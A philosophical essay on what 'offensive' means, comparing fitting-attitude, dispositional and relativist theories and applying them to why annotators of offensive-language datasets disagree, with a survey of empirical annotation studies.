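Liu uses "fitting" differently from neo-sentimentalists. In Liu's sense, a white supremacist's offence at racial equality is fitting because equality violates a norm the supremacist endorses, but it is not apt, because others have no reason to accept that norm. With Liu's notion of fit, the fitting-attitude biconditional would imply that racial equality is offensive. Aptness is therefore closer to what fitting-attitude theorists mean by merit, though Liu offers universalizability only as a necessary condition for aptness and allows for others.

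Liu also distinguishes offence at an act itself from offence at the message it sends. The coded insult sends a message of contempt for Jews, which violates a norm of equality that everyone has reason to accept. The friendly comment sends no such message, and Liu holds that whether offence at a message is apt depends on what the speaker intends. But saying the n-word may itself break a social norm, and offence at that can be apt even when the speaker means no harm. Whether it is apt here depends on how far the norm extends. The friends have good reason to accept a norm against outsiders using the word, but it is less clear that they have reason to accept one against using it with each other. Insiders may disagree partly about this.

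Emily McTernan, a political philosopher, gives a narrower account in *On Taking Offence* (2023). For McTernan, offence is about social standing, the respect and consideration that a person can expect from others. By McTernan's definition, which Bennett (2024) quotes in *Should I get angry*, a person takes offence when they believe, judge or perceive that an act is an affront to their standing, feel estranged from whoever did it as a result, and so tend to withdraw from that person. They may withdraw only slightly, with a raised eyebrow or a sudden coolness. By withdrawing, they signal to others that the act was unacceptable and so help to maintain or change social norms. In a lecture reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended?*, McTernan contrasted this with the common view that offence is just hurt feelings, and argued that saying "I didn't mean to offend" often makes matters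 worse because it reveals that the speaker hasn't understood the affront.

Anger, in contrast, makes people approach and attack. A neo-sentimentalist could therefore revise the biconditional to say that something is offensive if and only if it merits withdrawal rather than hostility. Bennett argues, however, that McTernan has not shown when offence is the better response, since anger can also mark an affront and defend a person's standing. McTernan suggests that offence suits minor slights, for which anger would be too much, but anger can be as mild as irritation. She also notes that offence demands less of a person than anger does. Bennett regards this as a merely instrumental reason, which shows that offence is convenient but not that the situation merits it.

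Bennett sketches a different answer, based on what withdrawal expresses. Kneeling expresses reverence well because being physically low corresponds to being lower in stature. Similarly, withdrawal suits a person who belongs to the same moral community and has broken its basic terms, because it temporarily takes back some of the recognition that members owe each other. This brief proposal is about merit, but it leaves open how serious a violation must be and how to tell when a situation calls for attack instead.

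McTernan and Liu also disagree about who can appropriately take offence, which matters because annotators often judge comments about groups they don't belong to. On Liu's theory, a non-Jewish annotator who understands the coded insult can aptly take offence at it, because it violates a norm of equality that the annotator shares. McTernan thinks that people who take offence on behalf of a group with which they have no close connection are mistaken about its object, and that indignation would be more fitting. The annotator could still correctly label the insult "offensive", but the label would then mean that the comment merits offence from Jewish readers rather than from the annotator.

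## Whether merited offence and actual reactions can come apart

If offensiveness were the reaction of a particular pool of annotators, the pool could never be wrong about it. Under the other theories a pool can be wrong, but the theories differ on when, as four cases show.

### Four cases

In two of the cases already described, the annotator pool misjudges a comment out of ignorance. Most of its members don't know the dialect, so it rates the friendly comment as offensive, and hardly any know the code, so it rates the coded insult as harmless.

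In the next case, the people of a town love cruel jokes, and their favourite target is a man with a stammer. They all know exactly how much the jokes hurt him, and that is part of the fun. Nobody takes offence, not even the man, who grew up there and thinks this is just what jokes are like. Annotators hired from the town label the jokes "not offensive".

Finally, suppose a company pays annotators a bonus for every comment they flag, and they flag a recipe for lentil soup.

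If a remark is offensive whenever this pool labels it offensive, all these labels are correct, and the soup recipe is offensive. If a remark is instead offensive whenever the pool feels offended by it, the soup labels are false, because the annotators felt nothing. But this second definition only separates what annotators report from what they feel. If the bonus somehow made them really take offence at the soup, the labels would be true.

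The theory that appeals to normal people in standard conditions leaves more room for error. A bonus leads to error, because standard conditions don't include one and nobody minds the recipe without it. Ignorance does too, if standard conditions include understanding the remark. That requirement is easy to accept for the friendly comment, since a reader who doesn't know the dialect hasn't fully understood it. It is harder to accept for the coded insult, because most readers miss the code, which makes missing it statistically normal. A dispositional theorist has to count knowledge of the code as standard even though it is rare.

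The cruel jokes are different. If the town is unusual, the theorist can say that its people aren't normal and that outsiders' reactions determine whether the jokes are offensive. But if everybody came to share the taste for cruelty, laughter would be the normal reaction, and on this theory the jokes would no longer be offensive.

On a fitting-attitude theory, the pool is wrong in all four cases. The jokes merit offence and the soup doesn't, regardless of how many people laugh at the jokes or flag the soup. Robust realists give the same verdicts, though they don't explain offensiveness in terms of merit. An expressivist like Gibbard can also agree, since a visitor who accepts a norm against mocking a stammer can apply it to the town whatever the town's norms are.

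### Improving the judges, or fixing them in place

A dispositional theorist who dislikes the verdict on the cruel jokes can ask how people would react if they were better judges. More information won't help, because the townspeople already have all of it. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, calls this the problem of depraved reactions, and imagines a change in the atmosphere that leads people to approve of torture for fun. Vallentyne suggests reducing the problem by asking how people would respond if they were fully informed, fully rational and benevolent. Benevolent townspeople would presumably stop laughing. But the verdict changes because they are benevolent, and a critic will ask why benevolent reactions should count rather than cruel ones.

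The other option is to leave people as they are but specify which people count, namely us, now. Philosophers call this rigidification, because it ties a word to one set of reactions and keeps it tied to them when we describe other times and possible worlds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Peter Railton defines red things in this way, as things that look red to normal humans as they actually are. If everyone went colour-blind tomorrow, tomatoes would still be red. The version for offence is:

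x is offensive if and only if x would offend normal people as they actually are now, in conditions that are actually normal now.

If we all came to share the town's taste, the jokes would still be offensive by this definition. This matches how many people think about morality. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, observes that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. Simon Blackburn similarly says that if everyone came to think cruelty to animals permissible, that would only show that "everybody has deteriorated".

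Vallentyne argues that a rigid theory is a form of objectivism. We can pick out water as the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers, but what we pick out is a chemical, which would still be water if something else flowed in the rivers. Similarly, we might use our present reactions to pick out some underlying property of remarks, such as expressing contempt for a person who has done nothing to deserve it. A remark could have that property whatever anyone felt about it. Our reactions would then help to explain what the word "offensive" refers to, but offensiveness itself would not depend on them.

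Rigidification also looks arbitrary, because it lets people criticise every sensibility except their own. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith (1989) imagines someone who dislikes people who don't care about justice, and so would dislike any version of himself that didn't care. Smith argues that this makes the dislike no less arbitrary, because a selfish version of this person would dislike the actual one just as much. The people of the cruel town could also rigidify, by tying "offensive" to their own present reactions. They could then say that the jokes would be harmless even if everyone came to hate them, and that a kinder town would have deteriorated.

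In the table, "yes" means that the pool's labels are wrong.

| A remark is offensive if it ... | Friendly comment | Coded insult | Cruel jokes | Soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gets that label from this pool | No | No | No | No |
| would offend normal people in standard conditions | Yes | Yes | No, if everyone shares the taste | Yes |
| would offend fully informed people | Yes | Yes | No, if everyone shares the taste | Yes |
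| would offend fully informed and benevolent people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| would offend people as they actually are now | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless we are the cruel ones | Yes |
| merits offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the best judges decide or detect

If offensiveness is a disposition to cause certain responses, it can still differ from every response that anybody actually has. A tomato in a dark cupboard is red if it would look red in daylight, and a remark in an unopened letter may be offensive because of how a reader would react. But offensiveness can't differ from the response people would have in the conditions that the theory of offensiveness specifies.

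Even reactions under good conditions can differ from the offence a remark merits. Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependent", pointed out that good viewing conditions sometimes change the thing viewed. If a red chameleon is sitting in the dark on a green carpet and we turn on the light to check its colour, it turns green. It is therefore red in the dark, although it would look green in good light. Similarly, two friends may tease each other harmlessly about their weight when they are alone, but the same teasing could be humiliating in front of an impartial observer.

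Crispin Wright deals with the chameleon by moving the conditions to the front:

if conditions are good, then x is offensive if and only if a person in those conditions judges that x is offensive.

This implies nothing about the chameleon in the dark, so the chameleon is no longer a counterexample. It also implies nothing about remarks that no well-placed judge ever hears, so those remarks could be offensive in ways that nobody's opinion determines.

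Wright's statement is about judgments, which are closer to an annotator's label than to the annotator's emotion. Even if it is true, we don't know whether good judges agree with the facts because their opinion determines the facts or because they are good at detecting them. Plato raised the same question in the *Euthyphro*, where everyone agrees that the gods love pious acts but not on whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

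To decide, Wright asks whether the statement meets four conditions. First, anyone who has the concept must be able to know the statement a priori, by reflection alone. Second, the description of good conditions must be substantive. Third, that description must not presuppose any facts about the property in question. Fourth, there must be no better explanation of why judgment and fact agree. Pain fails the fourth condition, since people are right about their own pains because they feel them directly, not because judging makes it so.

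According to Wright, colour passes the test because we can describe good conditions for seeing it without assuming that anything has a particular colour. These conditions include the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day, an attentive viewer and normal eyesight. Shape fails because we have to look at an object from several sides to judge its shape, and we must assume that its shape stays the same while we do so. We also trust measurement over how a shape looks, and we learn from experience, not from the concept of a square, that things that look square have roughly equal sides when we measure them.

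The demand for substance excludes descriptions like "whatever conditions it takes to be right". Vallentyne shows why by imagining a being that, in suitable conditions, would see a thing as square if and only if it is square. Squareness still doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. Similarly, a remark is offensive if and only if people would judge it offensive in whatever conditions make them right about offensiveness. Even the most committed realist can accept this, because it is true of any property a judge could be right about.

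Wright's own moral example, judging that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive", is very close to an annotator's task. A good judge would have to examine Jones's motives and the consequences that Jones could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and pay full attention. The judge would also have to be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. But we can't say who is morally suitable without relying on moral facts, including facts about which remarks are insensitive, so a suitable judge gets the right answer by definition. The people of the cruel town are excellent judges of their jokes if we drop the suitability condition, but if we keep it, Wright's test doesn't support the idea that the judges' opinion makes the jokes offensive. Wright concludes that moral qualities are unlike colours, and also unlike shapes, which interact with other properties in many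 ways that moral qualities don't.

Some offensiveness may be closer to colour than Wright's example suggests. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) lists the humorous, the fashionable and the nauseating as properties that plausibly depend on our responses. Being a swear word seems similar to being fashionable. If everyone stopped minding the word, it would stop being a swear word, and nobody's sensitivity would have deteriorated. Annotators who know their own community may therefore have an authority about its taboos that they lack about contempt, which can be present whether or not they detect it.

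### The missing explanation

Johnston also argues that hardly any interesting property is response-dependent in the dispositional sense. When people say "She took offence because the remark was offensive", they seem to be giving a cause. Johnston's principle is that if a claim explains something, any claim that is a priori equivalent to it explains it too. So if offensiveness is a disposition to offend, "She took offence because the remark was such as to offend normal people in standard conditions" should also explain her reaction. But that is no more of an explanation than saying that a pill put somebody to sleep because it was the kind of pill that puts people to sleep. Since the original sentence does explain her reaction, the two claims about the remark can't be equivalent.

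The argument doesn't apply to "nauseating", since "The smell nauseated her because it was nauseating" was never a real explanation. Whether "offensive" is similar depends on the sense of the word. If it means "tends to offend", the sentence about the remark explains almost nothing. But the sentence is informative if "offensive" means "merits offence", because it then implies that she was responding to something about the remark and wasn't just tired or hoping for a bonus. So the argument counts more against dispositional theories than against fitting-attitude theories.

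Johnston's principle is open to doubt. Suppose a machine counts the sides of straight-sided figures and beeps when there are three. We can work out a priori that a figure has three sides if and only if it has three angles. But the machine beeps because the figure has three sides, not because it has three angles, which the machine can't measure. So an explanation can stop being true when we replace part of it with an a priori equivalent. Johnston therefore needs more than the general principle to reject the dispositional explanation of her offence, though the example doesn't show that this explanation is a good one.

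Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, defends a different kind of response-dependence, in which our responses explain why a word refers to a certain property but aren't part of that property. "Red" may refer to the way surfaces reflect light, because that produces the appearances people rely on when they learn the word. A tomato's being red then causes it to look red. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, proposes a change like the move from behaviourism to functionalism. Behaviourists identified pain with a tendency to wince and cry out, whereas functionalists identify it with the inner state that plays the role of causing such behaviour. By analogy, offensiveness would be whatever plays the role of causing offence in the right conditions.

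Pettit and Bradley each offer a way to keep the causal explanation, but neither helps someone who wants to reduce offensiveness to reactions. If offensiveness is a feature of the remark that causes offence in good conditions, then in bad conditions people can miss it or take offence when it isn't there.

### Offensive to whom

Many people would say that a remark is never offensive in itself, only offensive to someone. This is the most persuasive reason to think that offensiveness can't differ from people's reactions. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Andy Egan (2012) describes the problem that leads to this view. If values are whatever produces a certain response in us, it is unclear what to say when our responses differ. David Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions raised by his definition of value in *Dispositional theories of value*. A relativist answers that there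 are as many values as there are groups who respond differently. Jesse Prinz accepts this about morality, arguing that moral values vary between cultures because they depend on people's sentiments, which also vary.

Relativism implies that the friendly comment is offensive to much of group A but not to most of group B, and that nobody has made a mistake. It doesn't require a privileged judge, which is an advantage given the problems with Wright's attempt to describe one. Relativism also fits the poor agreement among insiders about reclaimed slurs, since there would be no single fact for them to agree on.

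Relative offensiveness is also useful in practice. One reader, commenting on the online essay *Subjective vs. normative offensiveness*, suggests treating offensiveness as a relation between a remark and a person. We can then ask a speaker whether they expected a remark to offend a particular person, rather than whether it was offensive. That question has a factual answer, which people can agree on even if they disagree about morality.

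Relativism removes disagreements that seem real. Suppose a visitor calls the town's jokes offensive and the townspeople deny it. Under relativism, the visitor means that the jokes are offensive to the visitor's community, and the townspeople mean that they aren't offensive to theirs, so both are right. *Response Dependence* raises this worry about morality in general, where two communities might only be able to "talk past one another". Vallentyne avoids relativism by treating an act as wrong if all the relevant people would disapprove of it, permissible if all would approve, and neither if they would disagree. The friendly comment would then be neither offensive nor inoffensive. Vallentyne thinks we can accept a small middle category but not a large one, and for offence it might be very large.

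Michael Smith's discussion of Leningrad suggests that relativism is right about some reactions and wrong about others. The people who defended Leningrad loved it because they had grown up there. They knew that Berliners loved Berlin for the same reason, and it would have been absurd to think the Berliners were mistaken. But people who fight for justice think it merits their devotion, and that somebody who doesn't care about it has got something wrong. Smith contrasts this with his own dislike of people who constantly grin, a dislike he would happily lose if someone gave him a method and a motive.

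We can ask the same about offence. A guest who minds elbows on the table might be glad to stop minding. Somebody who understands the coded insult would not want a pill that made it seem harmless, because they would then be missing something. Blackburn would resist Smith's further claim that people who don't care about justice are being unreasonable, since he thinks moral motivation rests on desires that we have to take for granted. But someone can refuse the pill because they think the insult would still be there after they took it, without thinking that everyone who would take it is irrational.

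Relativism also tends to confuse how a group reacts to a remark with whether offence at it is fitting for that group. Suppose McTernan is right that the coded insult merits offence only from Jewish readers. If none of them know the code, none will take offence, but the insult still merits it. So whether offence is merited can depend on the group without depending on how the group reacts. In another comment on the online essay, a reader makes a parallel point about morality, that an act could be objectively wrong for the members of a community, even those who don't believe it is.

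This distinction also matters for the cruel town, where a relativist might say that the jokes merit offence from visitors but not from the townspeople, because the town has its own standards. If those standards are just the sum of the townspeople's reactions, then what merits offence from them is whatever offends them. But if they are norms that the townspeople can misapply, the townspeople may be wrong by their own standards. For example, the town might have a rule against mocking people who can't answer back, and nobody has noticed that it covers a man with a stammer.

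### Properties that never come apart

Suppose philosophers one day describe ideal judges who, in every possible situation, take offence at a remark if and only if it merits offence. Actual annotators aren't ideal, so their reactions to the friendly comment would still differ from what it merits. But if the ideal judges' reactions never differ from what a remark merits, could something represent one without representing the other?

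Merited offence and actual reactions cannot differ if they are the same property. Vallentyne counts properties as identical whenever it is conceptually necessary that they have the same instances, and on that view "merits offence" and "would offend ideal judges" describe the same property. Vallentyne adopts this view because the paper is about actions themselves, not how people think of them, but also allows a finer way of counting, on which being green and heavy differs from being heavy and green because the parts come in a different order. Vallentyne says this finer way is useful for describing the beliefs of finite creatures, who don't see everything that follows from what they believe.

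There is also reason to think the properties themselves are different. If the ideal judges take offence because the remark merits it, then the merit explains the reaction. Nothing explains itself, so the merit and the reaction must be two facts, even if neither ever occurs without the other. Spencer Smith's *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* (2024) uses the same principle to argue against identifying a property like being blameworthy with whatever makes a person blameworthy.

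Two thoughts can differ even if they are true in the same possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hyperintensionality gives the example of Jack the Ripper. Everybody knows that Jack the Ripper is Jack the Ripper, but learning who he is under another name could save your life. If both names work as proper names usually do, the two identity statements are necessarily equivalent. A person could likewise believe that a remark merits offence without having any thoughts about ideal judges.

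It is harder to say what would make this true of a feature inside a network, which doesn't express its concepts in words. The answer may lie in how the network computes its output, just as the machine that counts sides detects three-sidedness rather than three-angledness because of how it works, although no figure has one without the other. A network might predict how a fair and well-informed hearer would feel, or it might check whether the writer expresses undeserved contempt. These are different computations even if they always give the same answer. However, a network that checks for contempt might represent only the contempt, and not that contempt merits offence.

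Some of the main theories of content explain what a state represents by the information it carries or by what evolution or learning selected it to do. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that none of these theories picks out content as fine-grained as the content we normally attribute to minds. If Egan is right, we can't use them to determine whether a feature represents merited offence or the reactions of ideal judges. Any answer would have to come from something else, such as how the network computes the feature or how the rest of the network uses it.

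## What ratings report and why annotators disagree

Two annotators who give the friendly comment different labels may be answering different questions. One might be reporting their own reaction to it, and the other predicting how most readers would react. Both could then be right, so we need to know what their labels mean before we can say who is mistaken.

### Different questions behind one label

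Annotators can use a label to report their own reaction, predict other people's, judge whether a text merits offence, or apply a written rule. These uses can lead one person to different labels for the same text. Suppose an annotator understands the coded insult but has seen the code so often that it no longer bothers them. They expect most readers to miss it, but they think the post merits serious offence. Their guidelines contain a list of slurs that doesn't include "cosmopolitans". They would label the post offensive only if asked whether it merits offence.

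Instructions often don't separate these questions. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked how offensive each post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone", then averaged the two answers because they were highly correlated (0.86). But two answers can rise and fall together and still differ. Someone who doesn't mind swearing but knows that others do might answer 1 and 4 out of 5, and the average of 2.5 describes neither their own reaction nor the one they predict. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, told people to imagine reading a comment on Reddit and asked, "how offensive do you think it is?" An annotator could take that as a question about their feelings or about the comment.

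Perspective's developers define toxicity by combining a judgment about a comment with a prediction about its effect on readers. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, asked raters whether each text was a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion". The coded insult is disrespectful, but it will drive hardly anyone away if few readers understand it, so an annotator who followed the definition strictly would have to label it "not toxic". Perspective's score estimates how many readers would perceive a comment as toxic, so it is partly a prediction of whether readers would expect the comment to drive people away.

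Annotators often find a text offensive without thinking a website should remove it. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked US annotators whether comments on political news offended them and whether social media should allow the comments. In the general part of the collection, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23% of the comments they found offensive, and Independents 17%. A model trained on removal decisions would thus learn something quite different from one trained on offence.

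### Opinions and rules

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that anyone who collects labels should choose between two approaches. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions, and the labels are treated as a survey. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply a single view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how people see hate speech needs the descriptive approach, while a company enforcing a content policy needs the prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets fall between the two, so the labels neither survey opinion properly nor apply a policy consistently.

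To show the difference, they gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second using only a short definition. Agreement was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the control group, where 0 is again the level expected by chance.

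Most surprisingly, the control group had been asked about criteria but agreed no better than the people giving personal opinions, and the tweets that divided one group didn't differ systematically from those that divided the other. Without detailed rules, annotators apparently fall back on their own views, so we can't tell what a label represents from the wording of the question alone.

The agreement score of 0.78 shows that detailed rules produce consistent labels, but the rules may be bad. If the guidelines required annotators to label every use of the n-word as hateful, annotators would agree almost perfectly that the friendly comment is hateful, and they would all be wrong about whether it merits offence.

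When annotators disagree under the prescriptive approach, somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. Under the descriptive approach, the disagreement may be a genuine difference of opinion or a careless mistake, and readers can't tell which from the label. As a partial solution, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they based each label on, because most projects lose this information. If two annotators cite the same rule against slurs but disagree about the friendly comment, they probably read the rule differently. If they cite different rules, they may disagree about which matters more.

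The choice of texts and labels greatly affects the resulting classifiers. Weerasooriya and colleagues trained eight classifiers with the same architecture, each on a different dataset, and added a ninth from elsewhere. On three million comments about news videos, agreement among the nine was only 0.22 to 0.27.

### What developers want from annotators

Even if the question is clear, developers may care about the answer for different reasons. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can play: extension, evidence and authority.

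In the extension model, annotators stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every text. A label is right if the developers would have given it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its developers said they were fitting the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

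In the evidence model, annotators tell developers something the developers don't already know. Coyne notes that this could be a fact, such as whether a reply is true or harmful, or the community's view. The two require different annotators. Someone who doesn't know the code is poorly placed to judge whether a coded insult merits offence, but may still belong in a sample of public opinion. Developers who want the community's view can recruit a representative sample or look for people who are good at judging what others think.

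In the authority model, annotators are more like a small legislature. Developers have a reason to follow their decisions because of whom the annotators represent, not because the decisions are likely to be correct. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority, but thinks a representative group might if the developers agreed to be bound by its decisions. Even then, the group's decisions about what counts as "harmful" would have to express some reasonable view of harmfulness.

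Suppose most annotators in a pool label the friendly comment "offensive". If they are standing in for developers who know the dialect, the label is wrong. It is also wrong if it is meant to show whether the comment merits offence, but it may be accurate if it is meant to show what this community thinks. If the annotators have the authority to decide what counts as offensive, the label is neither accurate nor inaccurate, though we could still object that their decision is unfair to speakers of the dialect.

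Coyne also connects these roles to how developers combine labels. Developers can often justify taking the majority's verdict when annotators are giving evidence about a fact, but they should keep the percentages when annotators are giving evidence about the community's view, because then they want to know how opinion is spread. The usual losses train a model to predict the share of the annotator pool that would call a text offensive, so they suit an estimate of the community's view, whatever the developers intended.

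In practice, the roles are often mixed. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT team told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. Some annotators may have tried to match company policy while others used their own moral judgment. Goyal and colleagues wanted to learn how different groups see toxicity, yet they admitted only raters who got at least 75% of the screening questions right. But they left ambiguous examples about the groups in the study out of the screening, to avoid dictating the answers they wanted to study.

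The ambiguity remains when AI judges replace human annotators. Coyne suggests that when a language model decides whether a reply breaks a written principle, it draws on a vast amount of human text. Its verdict may reflect moral reasoning in that text, community standards, or both.

### Four explanations for disagreement

Annotators who answer the same question in the same role can still disagree. The disagreement may be noise from slips, fatigue and guesses on close calls. Some annotators may lack relevant knowledge, for example of a dialect or a dogwhistle. Some may share another systematic error, such as treating every swear word as an insult. Annotators may also have different standards for what merits offence.

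To help tell these apart, we can ask a new panel from the same group to rate the same texts, or give the original annotators the facts they may have lacked.

| Explanation | Fresh panel from the same group | Same annotators with more facts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Different labels | No consistent change |
| Missing knowledge | Mostly the same labels | Labels change |
| Other systematic error | Mostly the same labels | Little change |
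| Different standards | Mostly the same labels | Little change |

The last two rows are identical, so neither test can distinguish a difference in standards from an error that survives learning the facts. To call something an error, we need a separate way of finding the right answer. We can check a judgment about a written rule against the rule, and a prediction about other people by asking them. For merited offence, we need an argument about what merits offence, and the theories of value differ on what could make such an argument correct.

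The tests also depend on what counts as a fact. Annotators are less likely to call a tweet offensive when they know its likely dialect, which suggests that some offensive ratings come from not knowing the dialect. But a reminder about dialect may also lead annotators to give the answer they think the researchers want.

### Race, politics and moral outlook

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers mostly studied how ratings vary with who the annotators are and what they believe. In 2021, Sap and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and another 173 rate a set of 571, with six people rating each post in the larger set. Five of the 15 posts were anti-Black, including one asking why there is no white history month. Annotators who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs rated these five posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so such beliefs can account statistically for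 about a quarter of the variation between annotators (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the five posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white annotators 3.59.

The correlation is too strong to be noise and seems to reflect different views about what merits offence, but the study can't separate those from false beliefs about society. The questionnaire also asked whether discrimination against racial minorities is still a problem in the United States, which is partly a factual question. Someone who thinks discrimination has ended may consider the request for a white history month fair, and might change their rating if given the facts.

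In the 2021 study, Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they rated posts in African American English. Röttger and colleagues nevertheless cite the study, along with the earlier one on racial bias, as evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Politics mattered more than race. In the larger set of posts, conservative annotators gave somewhat higher ratings, and they were especially likely to rate posts containing the reclaimed n-word as racist. These results are some evidence against the idea that people object to the friendly comment only because they don't know the dialect. They aren't conclusive, because race is an imperfect guide to who knows the dialect, and many people who aren't Black now use it online.

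Pei and Jurgens did find racial differences. They recruited 262 people who matched the US population in age, sex and race, and had them rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. For the same comment, Black annotators' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than white annotators'. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly. The statistical model accounted for differences between comments but not between individuals in the same group, so a few unusually sensitive people in a small group could create an apparent group difference.

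Averages can also hide disagreement. Goyal and colleagues collected ratings of 25,500 news comments from three pools, one of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters, and one of raters who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment. The third pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. Yet on about 12% of the comments, the third pool's average differed from each of the others by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out.

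Some of these disagreements seem to arise because some raters lacked relevant knowledge. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called the comment toxic, and nobody in the third pool did. Another commenter sarcastically predicted that people would call a white man who had shot two policemen mentally ill rather than a terrorist. Everyone in the third pool called that comment toxic, and none of the African American raters did. The African American raters may have recognised an insinuation about black people in the first comment and a complaint about racism in the second.

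But the researchers chose these examples from the comments with the biggest differences, and small panels sometimes split by chance. If all ten raters decided by coin toss, the two panels of five would be unanimous in opposite directions with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. That would happen about 50 times in 25,500 comments. Most comments are much less contested than a coin toss, so the true number of chance splits is probably smaller. We need to know how often two panels from the same pool would disagree before we can conclude much from a single comment.

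Of the comments with large differences in ratings, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of the comments with no difference. This suggests that group membership affects ratings, although comments that mention a group may also be harder for everyone to rate.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to 4,309 people in 21 countries, who each rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries and Latin America and lowest in Oceania and East Asia, but the regions were less than half a point apart. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned vulgar or hurtful words used to insult somebody. The definition narrowed the regional differences but didn't eliminate them, just as Röttger's control group still disagreed despite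 having a short definition.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Some people consistently give higher ratings than others across many comments, so these differences aren't just slips. They may not be differences in standards either, because one person may use the top of a scale more freely than another who is equally offended. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values are far more important than geography. People who cared more about avoiding harm to others rated comments as more offensive, but only by 0.14 points for each point their score for this concern was above their country's average. This effect can explain only a small part of the differences between individuals.

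### Repeating the vote

Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026), in *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, compared offensiveness ratings from four groups in the United States (Christians, conservatives, liberals and ecologically conscious people). They wrote 2,532 neutral sentences about 212 controversial topics, such as "(S)he consumes pornography." Annotators imagined overhearing each sentence about a friend who shared their values, and said whether they found it offensive. Five people from each group rated every sentence, and the majority decided the group's label. In total, 1,339 sentences were labelled offensive by at least one group, but only 152 by all four.

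The researchers then recruited new panels from the same groups to rate 200 of the sentences again. Agreement between the old and new majority votes was at least 0.61 in every group, so most of the labels can't be noise. Christians and conservatives had the most similar labels of any two groups, with a correlation of 0.58. The two measures are roughly comparable for yes-or-no labels, so Christians and conservatives agreed with each other almost as well as the two panels from the least consistent group did. The repeated votes are therefore good evidence that some of the groups differ, but weak evidence that Christians and conservatives do.

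Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation here, because the sentences are simple and contain no coded language, and the objections follow a clear pattern. People tended to object when a sentence linked their friend to something their group disliked or separated the friend from something it liked. Sentences about preventing others from doing something offended liberals on 63% of topics and Christians on 23%.

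This is the best evidence in these studies for a real difference in standards. But it shows a difference in what people mind hearing about a friend, and people can differ in that without disagreeing about what merits offence. If the friend really does drive a large luxury car, an environmentalist may dislike hearing about it without thinking the speaker has done anything wrong. And even when two groups disagree about what merits offence, consistent votes don't show that both are right.

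### Predicting what offends other people

Predictions of other people's reactions are easier to check than judgments about whether offence is merited. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked 753 Democrats, Republicans and Independents whether each of 2,310 YouTube comments offended them, and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it. They called the predicted reaction vicarious offence and compared the predictions with what members of those groups had said about themselves.

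Republicans made the worst predictions, and their own reactions were the worst predicted. Democrats and Independents agreed more about what would offend Republicans than any other two groups agreed about a third, but neither predicted Republicans' reactions well. Annotators can therefore agree closely on a question with a definite answer and still get it wrong. A developer who recruited only Democrats and Independents might conclude from their agreement that the labels were reliable.

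The check isn't perfect. Each comment usually had only six or seven Republican raters, and their majority view might not match that of Republicans in general. Some people may also say that a comment from the other side offends them when it only annoys them. But neither problem easily explains why Democrats and Independents made similar mistakes, so the two groups apparently shared a mistaken picture of Republicans.

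In 2023, ChatGPT's predictions of vicarious offence matched the human answers poorly. Wiegand and colleagues found that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, did much better on their sentences. When they asked it whether a particular group would find a sentence offensive, it scored 75 out of 100 at matching that group's majority, close to the 81 scored by a single member of the group. When they asked about "the average person" instead, it scored 68.5, so it could distinguish between different groups' reactions.

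### Whether hate and offence are different things

All these studies treat disagreement as information about the annotators. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that this is a mistake for racism, sexism and other forms of prejudice, which it calls "isms". If every annotator's view is equally valid, then a sexist's opinion about what is sexist counts for as much as anyone else's.

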